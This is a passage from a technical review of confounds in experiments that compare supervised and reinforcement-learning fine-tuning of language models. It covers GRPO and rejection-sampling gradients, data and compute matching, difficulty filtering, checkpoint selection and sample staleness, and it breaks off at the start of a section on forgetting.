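# Experimental confounds in comparing supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

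## How do supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning differ, and what would a fair comparison hold fixed?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning are the two main methods for further training a language model that can already predict text. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It produces a response to a prompt by sampling one token after another, so it also assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it this way. Both methods start from an existing model, the run's base model, which may already have had instruction training. Both adjust its parameters to make some responses more probable and others less. In SFT, a developer supplies the responses to make more probable. In RL fine-tuning, the model samples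 responses itself, and a reward determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each.

Many papers train one copy of a model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and another with reinforcement learning (RL), then report that the copies end up with different abilities. The most famous such claim is that SFT memorises while RL generalises. These results are hard to interpret because the copies usually differ in more than the training method. Each training condition in an experiment is an arm, and a confound is a difference between two arms, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, ask whether the reported limits of SFT come from its objective or from the data and tests that researchers pair with it. This section starts with the formulas, because the two methods share more than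 their names suggest.

### The two objectives

SFT needs a set of prompts x, each with a target response y. If π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, the SFT loss is

L = −E[ log π(y | x) ]

where E is the average over the training set. Training lowers L. With natural logarithms, a target of probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and raising its probability to 0.1 brings the loss down to 2.3. The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so every token of the target contributes to the update. Nothing in the loss depends on whether the response is any good. Whoever chose the targets made that judgement beforehand.

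RL fine-tuning replaces the targets with rollouts, complete responses that the model samples during training. Something must then score them. In mathematics and similar tasks this is often a verifier, a program that checks the final answer and returns a score; elsewhere it may be a second model trained to grade responses. The objective, which training raises, is the expected reward

J = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from π itself.

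When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, J is the success rate. Many implementations subtract a penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where the KL divergence measures how far the tuned policy π has moved from a reference policy π₀, usually the base model, and β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 0.04, while *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses β = 0, so two experiments that both report on "RL" may differ in whether they apply the penalty.

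*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the RL method that most of the comparisons use, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains a second network of similar size to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt it samples a group of G rollouts and gives rollout i the advantage

A = (reward of rollout i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

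An update then raises the probability of every token in a rollout with positive advantage and lowers it for rollouts with negative advantage. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, which gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO also limits, or clips, how much an update can gain by moving the policy away from the one that produced the samples. In runs with a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath* and Chaudhry's study, the two policies are identical when the update is made, so clipping has no effect.

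Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) falls between SFT and GRPO. A developer samples rollouts from the model, keeps those that the verifier marks correct, and runs ordinary SFT on them. Later papers usually cite Yuan, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023), *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, for this method. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) instead uses "RFT" for training that maximises expected reward, which is RL.

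RFT shows that the source of the training text and the loss function can vary independently. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current or a very recent version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from people, another model or a much earlier version of the same model. RFT data are on-policy when training begins and become less so with every update, unless the developer samples new responses.

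### How the gradients are related

Take one prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, and let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly. Write ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. Summing over the correct responses y,

p = Σ π(y | x)

∇p = Σ ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x)

∇p = p × [ average of ∇log π(y | x) over the model's own correct responses ]

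The second line uses ∇log π = ∇π/π. The third follows because π(y | x)/p is the probability of drawing y given that the draw is correct. The quantity in brackets is the SFT gradient on the model's own correct responses, so the policy gradient with no baseline subtracted from the reward is that gradient multiplied by the success rate. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) and *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) both derive this result.

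Suppose p = 0.25 and the model samples eight rollouts, of which two are correct. The policy-gradient estimate sums the gradients of the two correct rollouts and divides by eight, since the six failures count as zeros. SFT on the two correct rollouts sums the same gradients and divides by two. The RL step therefore has the same direction as the SFT step but is a quarter as long. On a single prompt, a researcher could cancel this difference by changing the learning rate, the factor that converts a gradient into a parameter change.

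GRPO alters the multiplier. Subtracting the mean reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero over all of a policy's own responses. Dividing by the standard deviation does change it. For a 0-or-1 reward the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)) in the limit of large groups, and

p / √(p(1−p)) = √( p/(1−p) )

which at p = 0.25 is about 0.58. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reach the same idealised gradient from a general treatment of these methods as weighted supervised updates. About 0.43 of the 0.58 comes from raising correct rollouts and 0.14 from lowering wrong ones.

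Real groups are small. With eight rollouts and p = 0.25, one group in ten contains no correct answer, so all its advantages are zero and it contributes nothing. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups then gives a multiplier of about 0.51.

With many prompts the multipliers no longer cancel, because they determine how much each prompt counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the extra weight that GRPO's division places on a small gain in success rate. In large groups, this weight is about 4.6 for a prompt that the model solves 5% or 95% of the time, and 2 for one that it solves half the time. In groups of eight, the same finite-group formula gives roughly 2.5 and 1.9, so most of the preference for very hard and very easy prompts disappears. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the method, omits the division.

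RFT also weights prompts, and the weights can differ between two RFT experiments. If the developer pools all correct rollouts into one dataset, each prompt counts in proportion to how often the base model solved it. In Chaudhry's pooled dataset for prompts of mixed difficulty, about a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses. If the developer instead averages within each prompt, every solved prompt counts equally.

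### Where the equivalence ends

The identity holds when the responses come from the model itself, the model has not been updated since sampling them, and the number of samples approaches infinity, but ordinary SFT meets none of these conditions.

With off-policy targets, the mismatch is larger when the policy is less likely to produce the target. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrite SFT on a fixed target as on-policy RL in which the target earns a reward of 1/π(y | x) and every other response earns zero. A target that the policy would produce once in a thousand tries thus has an implicit reward of 1,000, and full solutions written by another model can be far less probable than that. Off-policy SFT therefore gives the largest implicit rewards to text that the model would rarely write, whereas the plain policy gradient gives every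 correct rollout a reward of 1.

It matters when the samples are drawn, because the first update changes the policy, and further SFT steps on the old samples no longer follow the policy gradient. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the policy that results if such training fits the successes perfectly. In his example, a policy chooses at random between two options that succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. Imitating its successes shifts the choice slightly and lifts the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, one hundredth of the way to the best attainable rate of 0.505. More passes over the same successes would add nothing, but each round of fresh samples multiplies the odds in favour of the better option by 0.505/0.495, and about 230 rounds bring its probability to 99%. An experiment that compares one round of RFT with hundreds of rounds of GRPO therefore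 also compares different amounts of resampling.

In expectation, wrong responses add no new gradient direction, because their average gradient is a negative multiple of the average over correct ones. In a small group, they do add one. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, and an invalid reasoning step appears in one of the correct rollouts and four of the six wrong ones. RFT trains on both correct rollouts in full, so half of its targets contain the bad step. GRPO lowers the step's probability because the step is less frequent among the correct rollouts (1/2) than among the wrong ones (2/3).

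Abdulsalam and colleagues tested this on a small model that they trained from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, a task where a program can check every intermediate step. Their RFT and GRPO arms shared prompts, group size, batch size, optimiser and KL penalty. RFT improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. RFT's output also contained many more invalid shortcuts. Because the same kind of model generated the training text in both arms, this is unusually direct evidence that something in how GRPO uses its rollouts matters, at least in this artificial setting.

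### What a typical comparison changes at once

Few comparisons are matched this closely. A study that compares SFT and GRPO as developers usually run them changes most of the following at once.

| Feature | Usual SFT arm | Usual GRPO arm |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | People or another model | The model in training |
| Responses per prompt | Often one | A group, commonly eight or more |
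| Failed responses | Left out | Used, with negative weight |
| Fresh samples | None after training starts | At every step or nearly so |
| KL penalty | None | Optional |
| Learning rate | Taken from SFT practice | Taken from RL practice |
| Number of steps | Follows from dataset size and number of passes | Set separately |

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example of the first rows of the table. Its basic SFT arm uses one correct response per prompt from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, while in the RL arm, the model being trained generates eight rollouts per prompt.

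The settings in the lower rows can differ widely. *DeepSeekMath* used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for GRPO. Those were successive stages of one training pipeline, but a researcher who used both values for two competing arms would introduce a fifty-fold difference. In Chaudhry's comparison on prompts that the base model sometimes solves, the RFT arm took 1,664 optimiser steps at 10⁻⁵ and the GRPO arm took 300 at 5×10⁻⁵. RL therefore doesn't always use a lower learning rate or take more steps than SFT.

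### Full recipes and single components

Whether these differences are a defect depends on what the experimenter wants to know. A developer with a base model, a set of prompts and a fixed budget may ask which full recipe works better in practice. For a fair comparison, both arms then need the same base model, prompts, tests and budget, and equal care in tuning. The learning rate and number of steps can differ, because sharing a learning rate that suits only one arm would spoil the comparison. Other researchers ask which component causes the difference in results, perhaps the use of failures or the fresh samples. They need arms that differ only in that component.

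Chaudhry trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with RFT and GRPO, using the same prompts and verifier. Only RFT received a search over learning rates and numbers of passes, so that poor tuning could not explain a GRPO win. In the main comparison, GRPO came out 10.9 percentage points ahead on held-out problems. Chaudhry left the number of training tokens and optimiser steps unequal, reasoning that learning from failures as well as successes is part of what distinguishes GRPO. This is reasonable for comparing whole recipes, but it leaves the effect of each component unclear. By Chaudhry's own account, the gap combines the effects of using failures, comparing responses within groups, refreshing the samples 300 times rather than never, a higher learning rate and more rollouts. A further arm, which repeated RFT for three rounds with new samples, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, but it also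 took more steps on more responses than the single-round version.

*DeepSeekMath* had earlier tried to separate the components by comparing successive methods. RFT with fresh samples beat RFT with samples from the initial model, mostly late in training, as one would expect if samples become stale. GRPO then beat RFT with fresh samples, and Shao and colleagues credited GRPO's graded positive and negative weights. But RFT selected responses by a rule that checked the answer, whereas GRPO took its rewards from a trained reward model, so the gain could have come from the weights, the reward model or both.

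### Confounds and mediators

The same variable can be a nuisance in one study and part of the treatment in another. On-policy sampling is the clearest example.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether GRPO's positive and negative weights work better than the plain SFT loss, but trains the RL arm on the model's own rollouts and the SFT arm on solutions from a larger model. If the RL arm does better, the source of the training text might explain the whole result. The researcher can remove this confound by training the SFT arm on the model's own correct rollouts.

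Training on the model's own text is one of the ways in which RL, as people practise it, produces its effects. That makes it a mediator, a variable through which the studied cause works, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL scores 60%, SFT on the larger model's solutions scores 50%, and SFT on the model's own correct rollouts scores 56%. A developer deciding whether to buy written solutions for SFT or run RL should look at the ten-point gap between RL and SFT on the larger model's solutions. A researcher interested in the loss should look at the four-point gap between RL and SFT on the model's own rollouts, and only if those two arms also match in the other rows of the table.

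Researchers who want to hold authorship fixed still face a choice, because the two arms have different policies after one update and their fresh rollouts will differ too. They can record the RL arm's correct rollouts and replay them to the SFT arm. The text is then identical wherever both arms use it, but it becomes off-policy for the SFT arm as the models drift apart. Alternatively, they can let each arm sample for itself, as Abdulsalam and colleagues did, which keeps both arms on-policy but lets the texts diverge. No design can keep the text both identical and on-policy for both arms throughout a run, so researchers comparing components have to state which property they kept.

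## Did both methods get the same data and the same compute?

An SFT arm and an RL arm can use the same list of problems and still learn from very different amounts of text. *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on identical datasets, using either SFT alone or GRPO alone. GRPO raised the success rate on 132 test problems from 9.1% to 23.5%, and SFT raised it to 34.1%. But SFT could imitate a ready-made solution to every training problem, while GRPO could reinforce only the solutions the model sampled. One explanation the paper offers is that a model this size cannot reliably find good solutions from scratch on a limited training budget.

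The imbalance often favors RL instead, because an RL arm may draw eight responses to a prompt for which the SFT arm gets one. Hou and colleagues tested how much of the gap between the methods disappears when SFT gets more responses per prompt.

### Four ways to match the data

Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,391 mathematics problems from the DAPO dataset. Their GRPO run made roughly one pass through the problems and drew eight rollouts for each. They tested every model on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve general-reasoning benchmarks covering subjects such as science, planning and everyday physical knowledge. GRPO raised the average mathematics score from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average general-reasoning score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did about as well as GRPO in mathematics but scored well below it in general reasoning.

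The SFT responses came from two sources, the larger model Qwen3-14B and the finished GRPO model. For each source, the researchers matched the SFT dataset to the RL run by four rules.

| Matched quantity | Training pairs | Contents of the SFT dataset | General-reasoning score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 15,000 | One correct response per prompt | 38.7 with the GRPO model's responses, 34.9 with Qwen3-14B's |
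| Solvable prompts | About 10,000 | One correct response for each prompt that the RL run solved at least once | Higher than with matched prompts |
| Correct rollouts | 39,623 | As many correct responses per prompt as the RL run produced | Slightly below RL |
| All rollouts | 138,264 | The same number of correct responses, plus 98,641 incorrect ones | 43.7 with the GRPO model's responses, 36.7 with Qwen3-14B's |

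More data did not always help. The prompt-matched datasets contain solutions to roughly 5,000 problems that the RL run never solved, because the researchers allowed up to 128 tries per problem when collecting SFT data. When they removed those problems, the dataset shrank by about a third and general reasoning improved. They suggest that making a model imitate solutions to problems that are too hard for it can harm it.

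The last rule matches the number of responses, but SFT raises the probability of the 98,641 incorrect ones, whereas GRPO would lower it. Adding them still improved the score. To find out why, Hou and colleagues had two larger models grade the intermediate steps of 10,000 incorrect responses from each dataset. One grader rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%. They also replaced about 10,000 of the incorrect responses with new correct ones, which changed the score only from 43.7 to 43.4. That was only a tenth of the incorrect responses, so the swap could not have revealed much about the rest.

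A larger dataset also means more training, which could have produced the improvement by itself. To test this, the researchers kept four, two or one of the eight responses per prompt and trained for two, four or eight passes, to keep the total amount of training the same. General reasoning got worse as the number of distinct responses fell. Three passes over the 39,623 correct responses (118,869 training examples) also did worse than one pass over the full 138,264. This is good evidence that extra gradient steps do not explain the benefit of the larger dataset, although a learning rate chosen for one pass may not suit eight.

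### Where the best SFT data came from

Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises about as well as RL once it has the same number of rollouts. Their scores of 43.7 and 43.8 support this when SFT uses responses from the GRPO model. When the responses came from Qwen3-14B, nearly nine times as much data raised the SFT score by only 1.8 points and left it 7.1 points behind RL. More data therefore closed the gap only when the responses came from a model already trained with RL.

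Mixing the two sources helped a little. With one response per prompt, the best dataset combined 70% GRPO-model responses with 30% from Qwen3-14B and scored 40.1. At the full 138,264 pairs, a 90/10 mixture scored 44.4, and mixtures with more Qwen3-14B text scored 42.9 and 41.3. The 44.4 is 0.6 points above RL, which the researchers take as a sign that SFT can generalise better, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone. When they repeated the experiment on another base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50 and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for RL. The best ratio was different in each of the three settings, and the researchers identified it from the test scores, so they were comparing the best of several SFT runs with a single RL run. These results are better evidence that the two methods are roughly equal than that SFT is better.

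In each of these settings, at least half of the best dataset came from the RL-trained model. Sampling from that model collects the solutions that RL found and reinforced, and SFT then trains a fresh base model to reproduce them. The experiment is fairly clear evidence that the SFT loss can reproduce most of the general-reasoning gain from RL, but it does not show whether SFT could have achieved that gain without an RL run to supply the data.

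An arm trained on an equal number of correct responses from the untouched base model would test this directly. If it also reached about 43, the amount of data would be the main factor. If it stayed near 38, the RL run would have contributed something that ordinary sampling does not provide. The study's two data sources are not enough to tell, because Qwen3-14B differs from the base model in size and training, and its text may suit the smaller model less well, as discussed in the next section.

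### Do larger datasets help by adding rare methods?

Hou and colleagues propose that more responses help because they contain more ways to solve a problem. They had the model Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response, such as parity arguments or proof by induction, and grouped the labels into 138 methods. A few methods were common and many were rare. The dataset covered 101 methods with one response per prompt from the GRPO model and 132 with eight. Models trained on the larger datasets also used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, two of the general-reasoning benchmarks.

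The researchers usually count a method as covered when it appears at least 100 times in a dataset. In a sample eight times as large, more methods will reach that threshold even if their proportions stay the same, so higher coverage partly reflects sample size.

In a more direct test, they built an SFT dataset from responses that used only the common methods, which made up 80% of all uses, and compared the resulting model with one trained on unrestricted responses. On MMLU-Pro, the restricted model used rare methods 455 times, against 550 for the other model, and reached a correct answer with them 40 times, against 108. On MMLU-Pro+, it did so 21 times, against 84. So the contents of the training data do affect which methods a model uses successfully. But they gave no overall scores, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the improvement from 38.7 to 43.7 depends on rare methods. Several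 of the SFT models also score below chance on MMLU-Pro, which makes the results on it harder to interpret.

The study supports the idea with a mathematical analysis of a one-layer transformer. Each question has K correct answers, and each answer goes with a particular cue in the prompt. One answer per question dominates the SFT data, while the RL reward is the same for all K. After one large update, both models solve the training questions. Each test prompt contains only one of the K cues. The RL model's error is of order 1/K³ whichever cue appears. The SFT model is guaranteed the same error only for answers that made up at least 1/log K of its training data, and for answers that made up less than 1/K, its success rate is at most one half.

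This result follows largely from the assumption that the model starts with no preference among the correct answers, which leads RL to reinforce them equally. A real base model prefers some methods to others, and the policy gradient weights each correct response by its current probability, so RL would strengthen the common methods most. The theorem's condition also concerns each answer's share of the data. Drawing eight times as many responses from the same source doesn't change the expected shares, so the theorem can explain why balanced data help but not why a larger sample helped.

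### The prompts that GRPO skips

Two arms with the same prompts may still learn from different ones, because GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This chance is about 8% for p = 0.01, 90% for p = 0.25 and 34% for p = 0.95. GRPO therefore implicitly filters out many very hard and very easy prompts. The filter weakens as the group size grows. With 64 rollouts per group, the chance at p = 0.01 rises to 47%. SFT on supplied answers trains on every prompt in the dataset.

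Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that the filter could explain why RL generalises better, in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, a study of models that take both images and text. They sampled eight responses to each training item and called the item easy if all eight were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They ran SFT on each group separately. A filter usually changes the size of a dataset as well as its composition, as *ROSS* (2026) acknowledges for its own SFT experiments on saved rollouts. Lu and colleagues avoided this by cutting the three groups to equal size and training on each for 100 steps.

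The results were clearest when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to classify photographs. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test, ImageNet-R, shows the same kinds of object in paintings and other artwork. Training on hard items raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on ImageNet-R by 14.1. Medium items raised the two scores by 7.3 and 1.4 points, and easy items raised them by 1.0 and 2.1. The differences were much smaller on a second task, in which the model located a described object in an image.

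Lu and colleagues next compared filtered SFT with GRPO. They trained all arms for 600 steps, so the filtered arms repeated their smaller datasets more often. Averaged over four out-of-distribution tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.6 after ordinary SFT, 59.5 after GRPO and 60.4 after SFT on medium items only. SFT on easy and medium items did best, with a reported average of 62.1. However, the four scores listed in the paper average 61.1, which reduces the lead over GRPO from 2.6 points to 1.6.

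These experiments make a good case that hard items damage SFT's generalisation. In a further test, training on a dataset with 5% hard items lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points compared with training on one that had none. Hard items also produced larger gradients throughout training. This fits the earlier analysis of off-policy SFT, in which a target that the model would rarely produce acts like one with a very large reward. Hou and colleagues also saw an improvement when they removed unsolved problems, which supports the same conclusion.

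The evidence that GRPO's advantage comes from its filter is weaker. Filtered SFT can match or beat GRPO's score for reasons unrelated to how GRPO works, and the best filter in the study kept the easy items that GRPO skips. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The ranking changed when Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 3-billion-parameter model instead. GRPO then scored 50.6 on ImageNet-R, against 45.0 for SFT on medium-difficulty items and 35.0 for ordinary SFT, so filtering closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary SFT and GRPO.

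Chaudhry found no benefit from a similar filter in RFT. Restricting the data to prompts that the base model solved between one and seven times out of eight left RFT 2.7 points below RFT on the full mixed set, a difference Chaudhry considers too small to show a clear effect. The two findings are compatible. RFT already leaves out the most harmful material because it can't train on a prompt that the model never answers correctly, whereas the image experiments supplied a label for every item, however unlikely the model was to produce it. A difficulty filter probably matters most when SFT targets come from outside the model.

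A fixed filter also only approximates GRPO's filtering. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of producing eight failures and being classed as hard. If GRPO returns to that prompt several times, it will probably find a success, and one correct rollout among eight receives an advantage of +2.65, far more than any rollout in an evenly split group. GRPO's filtering also changes during training. On Chaudhry's mixed prompts, the share of groups without a signal, whose rollouts have no effect on the model, rose from 26–29% in the first 25 steps to 61–70% in the last 25, as the model came to solve more of the prompts every time.

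Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) also studied the filter within RL itself, in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They used Reinforce, a plain policy-gradient method, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for incorrect ones. Dropping every prompt whose responses were all wrong raised the training reward considerably. Dropping prompts whose responses were all correct helped little, as did normalizing rewards by their standard deviation, which GRPO does. They conclude that GRPO outperforms plain Reinforce mainly because it ignores prompts whose responses are all wrong.

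In their own experiments, the variant that only subtracted the group's mean reward did not improve the reward, even though this also gives an all-wrong group zero weight. The benefit of dropping those prompts must therefore also depend on something else, perhaps on how the remaining prompts share the update. The harm from all-wrong groups also depends on the reward scale, since with rewards of 1 and 0 they would contribute nothing to plain Reinforce.

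### Counting the compute

Researchers can equalise budgets by matching prompts, rollouts, training tokens, optimiser steps or total arithmetic. Total arithmetic is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). By a common approximation, a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOPs to generate a token, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOPs, because running the model forwards takes 2N and computing the gradient takes roughly another 4N.

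Suppose that a GRPO arm and an RFT arm both use a 7-billion-parameter model and each draw 100,000 rollouts of 1,000 tokens, of which a quarter are correct. Generation costs each arm

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

GRPO trains on every rollout once, which takes three times as much compute, or 4.2 × 10¹⁸. RFT trains only on the 25,000 correct rollouts, for as many passes as the developer chooses. The budgets below assume 500 responses per optimiser step.

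| Arm | Rollouts drawn | Distinct responses trained on | Training tokens | Optimiser steps | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one pass | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 million | 200 | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| RFT, two passes | 100,000 | 25,000 | 50 million | 100 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| RFT, four passes | 100,000 | 25,000 | 100 million | 200 | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| RFT, eight passes | 100,000 | 25,000 | 200 million | 400 | 9.8 × 10¹⁸ |

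RFT can therefore use anywhere from less than two thirds of GRPO's compute to nearly twice as much, even when rollouts are equal. With four passes, the two arms match on rollouts, tokens, steps and FLOPs, but they still differ in the number of distinct responses, which is what mattered in the repeated-pass experiment by Hou and colleagues. Real differences can be larger than in this example. Chaudhry's two arms on easy prompts drew equal numbers of rollouts, but RFT trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on 12.4 million.

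Several other uses of compute are easy to miss. A KL penalty requires the base model to process every rollout, which would add 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs in the example. Generating responses with a model twice the size takes twice the compute. Hardware runs less efficiently when it generates text one token at a time than when it trains on finished text, so a comparison in hours may favour SFT more than a comparison in FLOPs. Lu and colleagues measured training time, including the sampling for their difficulty filter, and found that filtered SFT was 4.9 times as fast as GRPO on the photographs and 3.2 times as fast on the object-location task.

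Some methods differ too much for matching any one of these measures to make the comparison fair. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) compares SFT on a stronger model's rollouts alone with an RL method that learns from both the stronger model's rollouts and the trained model's own. Matching the amount of text from the stronger model would give the RL arm more text overall, while matching total text would give the SFT arm more text from the stronger model. The paper therefore rejects any single measure of budget as insufficient.

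By the same accounting, SFT took more compute than RL in the rollout-matched comparison from Hou and colleagues. They point out that matching all rollouts also matches the compute used for gradients. This is right if the responses have similar lengths, but it leaves out the compute used before SFT began. Take the compute needed to generate 138,264 responses with the 7-billion-parameter model as one unit. The RL run then takes about four units, one to generate the rollouts and three to train on them. SFT on the GRPO model's responses needs that run first, then at least one unit to sample the dataset and three to train on it, for a total of at least eight.

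Small datasets can take a lot of compute to build too. To get one correct response per prompt from the GRPO model, the researchers allowed up to 128 attempts, and 2,879 of the 17,391 problems never got one. If each of those problems used all 128 attempts, the search discarded about 369,000 responses, 2.7 times as many as the whole RL run generated. The final dataset had only 14,512 pairs, so comparing dataset sizes would make this approach appear to use less compute.

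The compute used for the RL run should count toward SFT's total when a developer has only a base model, because that developer would have to run RL first and SFT would be an optional extra stage after it. A developer who already has an RL-trained model and wants to pass its abilities to another model can ignore the compute used to train the first one.

### When the experiment stops

Even with a fair budget, a ranking can be misleading if the researchers look at only one point in training. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with a form of RFT that draws new rollouts at every iteration and limits each update much as GRPO does. RFT improved faster at first, but its progress slowed at around iteration 100, and GRPO later overtook it. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts with four responses each, so the slowdown came after about 410,000 rollouts. A study with a budget of 100,000 rollouts could have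 reported that RFT was better.

The final gap was small. GRPO averaged 56.3 and RFT 56.1 on a Qwen model, and 28.4 and 27.6 on a Llama model. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a loss of variety. Training only on successes quickly concentrated the model's probability on fewer responses, making it less likely to find new solutions. When they loosened the limit on how far an update could raise a token's probability, responses stayed more varied and RFT did better late in training. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw RFT take a similar early lead and later level off in their symbol-rewriting task, so the pattern is not limited to mathematics problems. Plotting score against compute for both methods would show where the curves cross, which can't be seen from a single final score.

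Researchers must also choose which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to test. Chaudhry always used the last one. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained for 1,500 steps but reports step 1,000 in its main table. For each RL run on one of its datasets, *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports the checkpoint with the highest combined accuracy on three years of the AIME, a mathematics competition.

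Choosing the checkpoint by its test score inflates the result, and the inflation grows with the number of checkpoints. Suppose every checkpoint in both arms has the same true accuracy, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of ten checkpoints will score about 3.1 points above their true accuracy, and the best of two about 1.1. An RL arm with ten checkpoints would therefore appear to beat an equally good SFT arm with two by about two points. Neighbouring checkpoints tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect is usually smaller, but it still favours the arm with more checkpoints.

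Always using the last checkpoint avoids this bias, but the result then depends more on chance when training is unstable. Lu and colleagues' GRPO runs lost accuracy sharply between steps 300 and 400 on ImageNet-R and between steps 100 and 200 on one of the object-location tests, while filtered SFT stayed steady. A planned stop during one of those drops would have exaggerated SFT's advantage. Developers who watch their runs would normally discard such a checkpoint, so a comparison of complete recipes should allow checkpoint selection for both methods. The selection should be based on validation problems that are not used in the final test, and both methods should have the same number of checkpoints to choose from.

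## Does the difference come from who wrote the training responses?

Even with equal data and compute, the SFT and GRPO arms usually differ in who wrote the training responses. SFT usually trains the model on text written by people or another model, while GRPO trains it on text it generated itself. Two loss functions and two sources of text make four possible arms, but the usual comparison runs only two, which differ in both loss and source. Repeating that comparison with more seeds or larger models would make the gap more certain but would not show its cause.

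One missing arm, SFT on the model's own text (RFT), is easy to run. RL on another model's text is harder, because the policy gradient is defined for responses sampled from the policy itself. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying each response's gradient by π(y | x)/q(y | x), where π and q are the probabilities that the model in training and the other model, respectively, give response y to prompt x. If the other model writes a solution once in ten tries and the model in training would write it once in a thousand, the factor is 0.01, and the solution has almost no influence. Without the factor, the update no longer follows the policy gradient. Most of the evidence therefore comes from RFT.

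### How recent is the model's own text?

A model changes throughout training, so text that it wrote itself can be more or less out of date.

| Sampling schedule | Model that writes the responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | The base model | Single-round RFT |
| Fresh draw each epoch | The model at the start of each pass through the data | RFT in several rounds |
| Slightly stale samples | The model as it was some updates ago | RL systems that generate text while training continues |
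| Fresh draw each step | The current model | GRPO with one update per batch |

A delay of one update between generating a response and training on it seems harmless. *DORA* (2026) describes an RL system that generates and trains in parallel. Its responses from one update earlier were correct 55.6% of the time, against 58.9% for fresh ones. But hard problems tend to need long responses, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap disappeared. This comparison measures the quality of the responses, not how much a model learns from them.

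Longer delays can harm training. *GAC* (2026) reports that at a staleness of 16, existing methods for stale data ended 4 to 5 points below GRPO with fresh samples, and that plain GRPO collapsed at 32. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) ran GRPO on school mathematics problems for 100 updates, with the base model writing all the responses for the first 96. Accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell to between 10% and 28%. When Pan multiplied each token's gradient by the correction factor, capped at 2, accuracy ended at 76–79% with equally old samples. A plausible reason is that uncorrected GRPO keeps lowering the probability of failed responses that the model has already stopped producing, whereas the correction factor shrinks towards zero for those responses.

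Pan's first results made the corrected method look much worse, partly because one training program reused its first batch for 33 updates. Experiments on the age of data therefore need a check that each arm received new data when it should have.

SFT can also work less well with old data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used the SFT loss to train a model to reason in fewer words. Responses quickly became shorter and accuracy held up with continual resampling, but with a fixed dataset, responses became only a little shorter and accuracy fell substantially.

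### Fresh responses and forgetting

The most direct study of authorship measures forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during training on a new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each run had one target task: following instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then tested the model on the other two tasks and on one mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks.

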